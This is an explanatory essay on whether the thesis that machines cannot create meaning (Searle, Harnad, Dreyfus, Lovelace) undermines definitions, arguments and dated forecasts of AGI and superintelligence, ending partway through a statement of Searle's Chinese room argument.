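# Does the claim that machines cannot create meaning undercut arguments for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence?

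## What it means to say that machines cannot create meaning

Some philosophers and scientists hold that computers handle symbols without ever giving them meaning. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the weather, and it writes "take an umbrella, it will rain". On this view, the chatbot meant nothing by it, even if the advice is good and it does rain. The meaning comes only from the people who wrote the text the system learned from and the person who reads the answer. Some who hold this view also conclude that machines will never match human intelligence, but that is a separate claim that needs its own support.

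Some people who say that machines cannot create meaning also think that neither artificial general intelligence (AGI) nor superintelligence will arrive. AGI is a system that can do nearly all the cognitive tasks people can do, at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, understand what they read and write. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the parties by what they require of understanding: some require only competent behaviour, some the right organisation of internal states, and some a connection to perception and action. In Nguyen's view, the disagreement is often more about these requirements than about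 any fact about the systems. The word "meaning" is at least as ambiguous, and an argument from meaning to the limits of machines can fail because it changes the sense of the word partway through.

### Intrinsic and derived meaning

Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of a person who believes that the weather is rainy today and so has a belief about today's weather. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, point out that this relation is odd. Nobody can sit next to Poseidon, because he does not exist, but people have had beliefs about him. In the same way, "it will rain" can be about a shower that never arrives.

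An object that does not think, such as a map, can still be about something. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, mentions a map of South Bend, Indiana, on which a curving blue stripe stands for the St. Joseph River. The usual explanation is that the stripe has derived meaning, which a thing has only because people use or interpret it in a certain way. Intrinsic meaning, also called original intentionality, is meaning a state has by itself, without anyone interpreting it. The standard example is a thought. The woman's belief that it will rain is about rain even if nobody else ever learns of it.

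A thermometer is a harder case because its column rises with the temperature even when nobody is looking, so it may seem to be about temperature without an observer. The computer scientist John McCarthy went further in 1979 and wrote that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle (1980) quotes and rejects this remark in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, arguing that people talk this way about thermostats, adding machines and automatic doors only metaphorically, because tools are extensions of human purposes. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports that Fred Dretske held that one state of the world can carry information about another with no mind involved. But Dretske thought that to be a belief, a state also needs the right history, one of natural selection or learning.

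A drinks machine that Dennett and Haugeland describe shows how far derived meaning can extend. The machine accepts American quarters, and each one puts it into a state, Q, which one might gloss as "a genuine quarter, now". A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts it into Q, and then people say that the machine has made a mistake. Suppose the owner ships it to Panama. The mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from American quarter stock, and a standard vending machine cannot tell the two coins apart. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but in Panama the quarter-balboa is the right coin and accepting an American quarter is the mistake. What Q stands for, and when it is an error, depends on what people want the machine for.

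One simple device, such as the drinks machine, proves little about every possible device. Dennett and Haugeland call such cases "not really an argument", but report that they have convinced many thinkers that no artefact could have meaning of its own. If the chatbot is like a very elaborate drinks machine, its forecast is false on a dry day only because English speakers use those words for rain. Dennett himself holds that all meaning is derived, including that of thoughts, and that when people credit one another with beliefs they are using a tool for predicting behaviour.

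The phrase "by itself" also needs care. Searle later divided properties into those intrinsic to physics and those relative to an observer, but Preston finds in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence* that this division leaves some out. A heart pumps blood whether or not anyone takes it to be a pump, though "pump" is not a term of physics. A device is a computer, Preston argues, because engineers at some point assigned 0 and 1 to two of its electrical states. Its being a computer therefore depends on what people did in the past, not on what an onlooker thinks today. Preston compares this to currency. Derived meaning can depend on people in the same way, so calling the chatbot's meaning derived does not make it imaginary or a matter of taste.

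### Four readings of the claim

"Machines cannot create meaning" can deny a computer four different things.

The claim that machines cannot create meaning can mean that nothing inside a machine has intrinsic meaning. Searle is the best-known defender of this reading, through a thought experiment about a man who answers Chinese questions by following rules, without knowing any Chinese. On this reading, nothing that happens inside a chatbot is about rain, even when it produces the word "rain". Searle gives the similar example of a computer that is asked for 2 plus 2 and types "4" with no idea that "4" means 4. But Searle also wrote that brains are machines and that they think, and that something made of another material might think too. He denied only that anything could think solely because it runs the right program. "Machine" in this debate is shorthand for a computer running a program.

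A computer may also lack grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world it stands for. Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) compares a purely symbolic system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more entries. A chatbot in that position would connect "rain" with the words "wet", "cloud" and "umbrella", but not with actual falling water. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts a similar criticism from 2021, when the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots" that stitch words together by probability.

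On a third reading, machines cannot judge relevance, meaning which of countless facts matter to a given agent in a given situation. The woman at the door knows that the gale will turn any umbrella inside out, that her car is ten steps away, and that it is Tuesday. She easily sorts these facts by relevance because she is the one who will get wet. On this view, a system with nothing at stake has no such basis for sorting, and will eventually recommend an umbrella in a gale. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is the main source for this argument. From 1965 on, he argued that formal rules cannot capture key features of human mental life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he worked in a tradition that stresses the unspoken background to understanding. Haugeland later tied genuine intelligence to "a kind of commitment in how one lives", which he was willing to call love.

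On the remaining reading, the claim means that machines cannot come up with new ideas. A chatbot that tells someone to take an umbrella only passes on advice that people gave each other long before chatbots existed. This reading goes back to Ada Lovelace, who analysed Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century. According to *Human Creativity and AI* (2025), Lovelace's position was that the person who made a machine deserves the credit for any creativity its output seems to show. That could be true even if the machine produced one new theorem after another. Only the stronger claim, that machines cannot produce anything new, sets a limit on what they can do.

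A system can have one of these things and lack another. A robot that brings in the washing when its camera detects rain has a working link between the word "rain" and actual rain, which many philosophers would call grounding. Searle held that adding cameras and motors to a robot contributes nothing to understanding or intentionality, because the program inside still receives only symbols. Harnad, by contrast, thought that grounding was how symbols could get intrinsic meaning, and that the problem of grounding them could be solved. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that Searle is concerned with understanding, whereas Harnad asks how symbols inside a system can be meaningful whether or not the system understands anything. They argue that some language models, especially those adjusted using people's ratings of their answers, already have the relations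 to the world that their internal states need in order to refer to things. They expressly decline to say that such models understand.

Chess programs and living things also show that one kind of meaning can be present without another. A chess program can find a line of play that its programmers never thought of, even if Searle is right that its internal states are about the board only in a derived sense. Getting wet matters to a dog that comes in out of the rain, though the dog has no words to ground. A neighbour who repeats the forecast from the radio knows what rain is and cares about staying dry, but adds no idea of his own.

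### The main argument and the bridge premise

The argument against AGI has two premises.

1. No machine creates meaning.
2. Human-level general intelligence requires the ability to create meaning.
3. So no machine reaches human-level general intelligence.

The argument is valid, meaning that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be. Under the second premise, a machine with human-level general intelligence would create meaning, which the first premise rules out. The conclusion also covers superintelligence, since a system far better than the best people in virtually every domain could also do what people can do.

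The second statement is the bridge premise. Critics of AI usually focus on the first, but a claim about what computers lack implies no limit on what they can accomplish unless a premise connects the two. The content and plausibility of the bridge premise depend on how one interprets "machines cannot create meaning."

If the meaning in question is intrinsic, the bridge premise is that nothing could do nearly all human cognitive tasks unless its states were about things without anyone's interpretation. This is a strong claim, and Searle's work does not support it. His adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality", and his Chinese room matches a native speaker's answers while understanding nothing. So if intelligence is a matter of what a system accomplishes, the most famous defence of the first premise counts against the bridge premise. Dennett's view also counts against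 it, because if people have only derived meaning, human-level intelligence does not require the intrinsic kind. And if Dretske was right that learning can give a state genuine content, the first premise may be false of machines that learn. The argument needs a position on which people have intrinsic meaning, computers cannot get it, and the difference affects what they can do. Such a position is possible, but someone has to argue for it, and the last part usually goes undefended.

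If meaning is understood as grounding, the bridge premise becomes the claim that a system without ties between words and things will fail at too many tasks to count as general. Bakshi (2026) defends a version of this in *What General Intelligence Requires*, which defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, given enough time and information. Grounding is one of 23 constraints on Bakshi's list. A constraint stays on the list only if a system without the property would fall short of the definition in some non-trivial class of domains, so including grounding is nearly the same as asserting the bridge premise. The support for it is uneven. Bakshi observes that human concepts grow out of physical interaction with the things that words denote, but this is evidence about how people became intelligent, and humans are the only example we have. Bakshi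 acknowledges this problem and relies on the necessity test to address it, but the test works only if there is some way to tell what every possible intelligence would need. Another argument is that an agent whose symbols are not tied to the shared world could not be a witness or a party to a contract. That may be true, but such an agent might still be able to draft contracts very well.

Bakshi also does not go as far as the first premise. Bakshi concludes that no single advance in design, and no further growth in size alone, will produce AGI, but allows that designs already under development may meet some of the constraints. A person can accept the bridge premise for grounding and still expect AGI from machines with better connections to the world.

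If creating meaning instead means picking out what is relevant, the bridge premise is close to true by definition, because a system that could not tell what mattered in a new situation would do badly at medicine, management, housekeeping and most other things people do. The argument then depends on the first premise, which becomes the claim that machines lack this ability. Nobody can settle that claim by reflecting on symbols alone. If a machine keeps giving sensible advice about umbrellas in gales, car journeys and situations nobody prepared it for, either the claim is wrong or something else must explain the success.

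If the claim means that machines cannot have original ideas, it threatens superintelligence more than AGI. Much human cognitive work involves no new ideas, so a machine that never had one could still do a large part of it. It could not do all of it, since people also invent things and prove theorems, and a definition of AGI that requires "nearly all" cognitive work allows few exceptions. But it is hard to see how a superintelligence could greatly exceed the best scientists without ever finding anything they had not.

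There are therefore four arguments, each valid as long as "create meaning" keeps the same sense throughout. It is easy to mistakenly establish the first premise in one sense and the bridge premise in another. For example, someone might show, on Searle's grounds, that a chatbot's states have no intrinsic meaning, then reasonably add that general intelligence requires a grasp of what matters, and conclude that AGI is impossible. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without a reason to think that only states with intrinsic meaning can support a grasp of what matters.

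### Rebutting and undercutting

The claim about meaning can also be used more modestly, as what the philosopher John Pollock called an undercutting defeater. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock 1994) distinguishes two ways in which further information can defeat a reason for a belief. Suppose a wall looks red to someone, which is a good but inconclusive reason to believe that it is red. If the painter says that the wall is white, that is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion false. If the observer instead learns that red lamps are shining on the wall, that is an undercutting defeater. Red walls also look red under red lamps, so the lamps are no reason to think that the wall is another colour, but they are a reason to doubt that it would look red only if it were red. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the connection between the evidence and the conclusion, but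 leaves the conclusion open.

The main argument is an attempt at rebuttal. If it works, AGI will not come from machines, however impressive they look in the meantime. An objection to the bridge premise only removes this reason for doubting that AGI will come from machines, without showing that it will. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* has an example with the same structure. Someone who has seen only white swans believes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that they are not. Then Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon has removed a reason for doubting that all swans are white, but he has given no new evidence that they are.

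People cite a system's good performance as evidence that it has general ability, or is near it. The undercutting version of the claim about meaning is that if the system performs well without understanding, its performance is poor evidence of general ability, because it might do well on the tests and badly elsewhere. Bakshi argues similarly that rising scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their systems, are no evidence that a system meets the requirements of general intelligence, since the tests do not cover all of those requirements. In Pollock's terms, this is a reason to doubt that a system would score well only if it had general ability.

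Searle's paper also contains an undercutting argument, but it targets the inference from behaviour to mind. Searle agreed that anyone who met a robot that behaved just like a person would reasonably credit it with a mind until they learned that a formal program accounted for the behaviour. Learning this does not change what the robot can do, so it cannot by itself undercut the inference from a system's performance on tests to what it could do elsewhere. Undercutting that inference requires some reason to expect that a system without understanding will fail where nobody has tested it.

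This version does not need the full bridge premise. Even if general intelligence is possible without meaning, a lack of meaning could still make today's scores a bad guide to it. But this version supports a weaker conclusion, because doubting the scores doesn't show that machines can't be generally intelligent. Similarly, someone who learns about the red lamps should stop being confident that the wall is red, but should not conclude that it is white.

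## What forecasts of AGI and superintelligence assume about meaning

Arguments for AGI and superintelligence are mostly about what machines will be able to do. The people who make them usually define intelligence by what a system accomplishes, regardless of what goes on inside it. If none of an argument's premises is about meaning, the claim that machines cannot create meaning can weaken the argument only indirectly, by casting doubt on one of those premises.

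### Definitions of intelligence

One performance definition is precise enough to write as a formula. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and summarized what they had in common as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes in observations and acts, and the environment is whatever it interacts with. In the umbrella problem, the agent observes the sky each morning and either takes the umbrella or leaves it. The environment then returns a number, the reward, which is high if the agent stays dry without carrying the umbrella for nothing. Nobody tells the agent which skies come before rain, so it has to work this out from the rewards.

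Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent across all such environments at once:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything the agent has observed, received and done so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
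- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
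- $\sum$ means that one adds up the weighted rewards over every environment in $E$. The result, $\Upsilon$ (upsilon), is the agent's "universal intelligence".

Suppose there were only two environments, one that takes 2 bits to describe and one that takes 5. Their weights are 2⁻² = 0.25 and 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125. Agent A can expect 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one, so its total is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.2, or about 0.231. Agent B can expect 0.5 and 0.9, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.03125 × 0.9, or about 0.153. B has the higher unweighted average, 0.7 against 0.55, but A counts as more intelligent because the simple environment has eight times the weight of the complex one.

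The weights favour agents that try simple explanations first, which Legg and Hutter regard as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Narrow skill also scores low because the measure sums over all environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low total, since chess is one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. No program can compute $K$ in general, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, and practical tests could only approximate it.

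The formula does not refer to the inside of the agent, which could be a program or a person pressing buttons. Some of the definitions that Legg and Hutter started from did mention something like understanding. The American Psychological Association's includes the "ability to understand complex ideas", and the psychologist J. Drever wrote in 1952 of an individual's being aware "of the relevance of his behaviour to an objective". Legg and Hutter treat such capacities as possible causes of intelligence, and intelligence as their effect on what an agent achieves. They answer Searle in the same way. Understanding concerns them only if it makes a measurable difference to performance, in which case their measure already captures it in part.

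The measure therefore does not settle whether general intelligence requires meaning, as the bridge premise claims. If doing well in many environments requires understanding, a system without it will get a low score. Legg and Hutter describe a finding that would support the critics. If someone proved that no feasible machine could exceed a certain score, and that people do exceed it, then people would have some element that matters in practice and that no computer can reproduce. Legg and Hutter knew of no such limit on machine scores.

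In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that performs far better than people at nearly every kind of cognitive work that matters to them. This definition compares performance, though the word "intellect" may suggest a mind. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) explain in *Unsocial Intelligence* that Bostrom does not require human-like thought processes and takes no position on how a system's abilities must fit together, so long as the system matches or surpasses what human intelligence achieves.

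Google DeepMind's framework is closer to a test that someone could administer. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers would give the same tasks, which the system could not have seen in training, to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then report the share of people the system outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, want to measure what a system can accomplish rather than how it does it.

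Their framework does mention understanding when it defines learning as the ability to acquire "new knowledge, skills, or understanding", but testers would assess that by performance, like everything else. An earlier definition of AGI, in the 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding". The closest faculty in the new list is metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to control it. Creativity is not one of the ten faculties because Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can isolate and score it objectively. They hope to measure parts of it through tests of flexible thinking and problem solving. A critic who thinks that machines cannot have new ideas could fairly object that the framework tests for this only indirectly.

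Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to performance definitions more generally, because these definitions carry values that often go unstated. OpenAI defines AGI by "economically valuable work", which implies that other work matters less. An earlier DeepMind framework left out physical tasks without explaining why. Researchers say that a definition based on results is more useful, without saying for whom. Many researchers also assume that intelligence is only a means to whatever goals a system has. But intelligence could also be defined to include judging which goals are worth pursuing, in which case a machine that excelled at every task people gave it might still fall short.

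This is a good reason to ask who chose the tasks and why, but it does little to show that the forecasts are wrong. A machine that outperformed people at most paid work would change the world a great deal even if "intelligent" were the wrong word for it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also mention the argument that a definition of AGI should leave out thought processes, because it should not settle the empirical question of whether human-like results require human-like processes. A definition should not settle the bridge premise either. Anyone can make that premise true by including understanding in the definition of AGI, but then a machine might do everything forecasters expect of AGI without counting as AGI.

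### Chalmers's argument for superintelligence

A definition gives no reason to expect that anything will ever meet it. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies an argument for that. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

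1. People will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.
4. So AI++ will eventually exist.

Chalmers makes each step conditional on nothing stopping intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, as a nuclear war or a ban on the research might. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

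Chalmers supports the first step with an argument about copying the brain.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine, meaning that they will simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that every organ, including the brain, seems to consist of parts that obey natural laws. The second rests on the claim that a simulation can follow physical processes as closely as one likes, and on steady progress in understanding and simulating biological systems. The third is nearly true by definition, because an emulation behaves roughly as a person does, and Chalmers counts anything that behaves that way as having human-level intelligence.

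For this argument, Chalmers stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour, so the third premise can be true even if an emulated brain lacks a mind. A critic who holds that machines lack intrinsic meaning must therefore reject another premise, by arguing that the brain's capacity for meaning affects what people do and that no emulation could reproduce this effect. Some forms of dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, would imply this. Chalmers sees little evidence for them but does not consider the question settled.

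Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose gave a different argument against the second premise. They held that no computer could emulate human thinking, because human thinking depends on processes other than following rules. Chalmers replies that AI need not be a computer in the ordinary sense. If the brain uses some special physical process, engineers could perhaps build a device that uses it too. The claim that machines cannot create meaning would not apply to such a device either, because that claim is about computers running programs.

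Chalmers's second argument for the first step is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He concedes that evolution might have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat.

To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers needs an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Brain emulation doesn't qualify, because copying a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. He expects the method to be machine learning or artificial evolution, perhaps with emulated brains speeding up the search. Of his routes to AI, emulation depends least on any view about where meaning comes from, since it reproduces whatever produces the behaviour. But it supports only the first step, and the later ones rely on methods that do not copy the brain.

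The step from AI+ to AI++ goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities would design better machines. Chalmers adds the assumption, which he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation were 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the 49th would pass 100 times the starting level. But the gains might shrink. If they started at 10 per cent and halved with each generation, no generation would be more than about 21 per cent above the starting level. Chalmers calls this thesis, which does not involve meaning, the most crucial assumption of the step.

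### Dated forecasts

Good predicted in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by 2000, as Chalmers notes. Surveys collect such guesses from many experts. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a poll in which the median answer gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by some point between 2040 and 2050. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger survey, of 2,778 AI researchers, conducted in October 2023. They defined high-level machine intelligence as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore aspects of tasks for which "being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted on a jury, and added: "Think feasibility, not adoption."

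The combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The jury clause is the only part of the definition that comes close to addressing meaning, and it excludes cases from the definition. Bakshi's example of a machine that could not be a witness or a party to a contract would probably not count against high-level machine intelligence if the machine could do the associated work.

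The date itself deserves little weight. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the 50 per cent date moved to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Respondents also put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away when asked for its probability by a given year, but 17 years away when asked for the year by which a given probability would be reached.

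A newer panel gives a similar date for a narrower event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, said 2047.

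Other forecasters extend trends. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that models based on computing power, hardware investment and the amount of computation used in training put their central estimates for AGI in the 2030s. Task-length forecasts start from measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times human experts on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a system succeeds, for example, 80 per cent of the time. In April 2026 that length was an hour and a half, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. By 8 May a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

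It is harder to say what length of task would amount to full automation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) try to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. They admit that perhaps no finite task length corresponds to this. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, assuming that the gain doubles at regular intervals. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, so one doubling makes them twice as fast, a second three times, and a third five times.

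The same group, the AI Futures Project, brought its dates forward sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

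*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that AI researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion (a rapid cycle of AI improving AI) will produce systems more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50 per cent.

| Forecast | Event | Evidence used | Assumption about understanding |
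|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people: 50% by 2047 | Researchers' judgement | None in the question; respondents may have had their own |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work: median 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Judgement of a panel of experts | None in the question; respondents may have had their own |
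| Compute-based models in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | AI does most economically valuable work at human level or above: 2030s | Trends in hardware, investment and training | None stated; more computation has to keep bringing more ability |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Companies would give up human coders before AI coders | Task lengths, engineers' speed and revenue | None stated; these trends have to track the ability to replace engineers |
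| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Companies would choose AI researchers over the best human ones: probably 2027 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic | None stated; AI has to take over the rest of research too |
| Erdil, in Patel, November 2026 | Full automation: median 2040 | Erdil's own judgement | None in the event forecast |

None of these forecasts is about whether machines will understand anything. But some researchers may have given late dates because they doubt that machines understand enough to do every task, and the published averages cannot show how many did so for that reason.

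The open disagreements are about things other than meaning. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the belief in imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than people, and those systems will rapidly transform the world. Williams points out that each claim combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mostly about speed. People also disagree about how much progress would accelerate if AI automated AI research, so METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about hypothetical test results. Lifland and colleagues mention a dispute over whether the length of tasks AI can complete will grow faster than exponentially.

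Forecasts of faster progress have been more accurate so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had expected too little progress, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Progress also outpaced Todd's own estimate of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. These results are a reason to distrust forecasts that put AGI far off because AI seems to advance slowly, but they are weaker evidence about tasks that nobody has scored.

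### What the forecasts take for granted

Forecasters still make assumptions about ability. They assume that one can compare the abilities of people and machines, that success on measured tasks carries over to unmeasured ones, and that the available data and feedback are enough for machines to learn the abilities they lack. Those who expect superintelligence soon also assume that AI can do AI research.

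The claim that machines lack intrinsic meaning does not by itself threaten any of these forecasts, because they all concern what systems can do. The man in Searle's room answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker, even though he doesn't understand the language. Claims about grounding, relevance and new ideas are more of a threat, because each implies that machines will fail at something.

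Comparing human and machine intelligence is difficult for reasons unrelated to meaning. Legg and Hutter do not know how a human would score on their measure of intelligence, but suspect that the score might not be very high, because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. Forecasters can avoid this problem by comparing results task by task. For example, a client can tell which of two tax returns has fewer mistakes without a theory of intelligence. Chalmers shows that even the argument for superintelligence does not need a single scale of intelligence. It is enough if some ability, such as programming, helps a system build others that have more of it, and if abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning, improve along with it.

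The assumption that ability carries over to new situations is more open to challenge. Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. The best evidence that today's systems are less brittle is the breadth of their improvement. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 judgements by experienced workers of how well AI did on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. AI improved across many kinds of task at once, rather than in sudden jumps on a few. If the trend continues, AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88 to 97 per cent of the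 time by 2030.

However, this forecast covers only work that AI can do in text, and only to a minimally sufficient standard. Someone who thinks words are not enough without ties to things can accept all of it and still expect AI to struggle with wiring a house. Someone who thinks machines cannot tell what matters can expect AI to struggle in unusual situations, which a sample of ordinary tasks may miss. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests have large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Predicting test scores does not help much either, because forecasters can get the scores right and still misjudge what happens outside the tests. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue.

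The assumption about data and feedback matters most in fields where nobody can check answers automatically. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues from rapid progress in "verifiable domains", such as mathematics, that AI will do AI research as well as the best people within a couple of years, and that this will lead to AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030. A program can check a formal proof and reward the system that found it, but no program can check in the same way whether a manager settled a quarrel well. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026), Patel concedes that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work.

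Two kinds of claim about meaning bear on these forecasts, one about grounding and one about relevance. If grounding requires contact with the world, more text will not provide it, and developers will need other data, for example from cameras and robots. That would take time and money, but it would rule out AGI only if those data were impossible to get or use. The claim about relevance raises a more basic problem. Legg and Hutter's agent receives a signal that indicates how good its situation is, so someone else has already decided what counts as success. The agent still has to discover which features of the sky matter, but it never has to work out whether staying dry matters. If much human work consists of deciding what would count as doing it well, machines may have no reward to learn from. Forecasters have to assume either that people can supply enough of this feedback or that machines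 can learn without it.

AI may also need new ideas to do AI research. METR's estimate suggests that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic considerably, but people could still be supplying the ideas while AI writes the code and runs the experiments. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median researcher gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. Someone who accepts METR's estimate but denies that machines can have ideas of their own should expect the speed-up to level off before companies can do without human researchers. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to be able to do without them in 2027.

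## Whether the Chinese room argument limits what machines can do

Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument that computers have no intrinsic meaning. It would count against forecasts of AGI only if it also showed that computers cannot do some things that people can.

### The thought experiment

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In Searle's example, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. People who hear this story will say that the man did not eat the hamburger, though the story does not state this. Schank's programs could give the same answer because their programmers had supplied a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories and explained how people understand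 them.

Searle imagined doing the program's work himself. Someone locks him in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him how to match symbols in one batch with symbols in another purely by their shapes, and which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. With practice and better rules, his answers become "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers". He also answers questions about stories in English. People outside find both sets of answers equally good, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

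Searle concludes that Schank's computer understands nothing either, because it has nothing he lacks in the room. He is arguing against what he calls strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states. He has no objection to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

### From symbols to meaning

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the argument that Searle published in 1984. The argument uses "syntax" for the rules for handling symbols by their form, and "semantics" for what the symbols mean.

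1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
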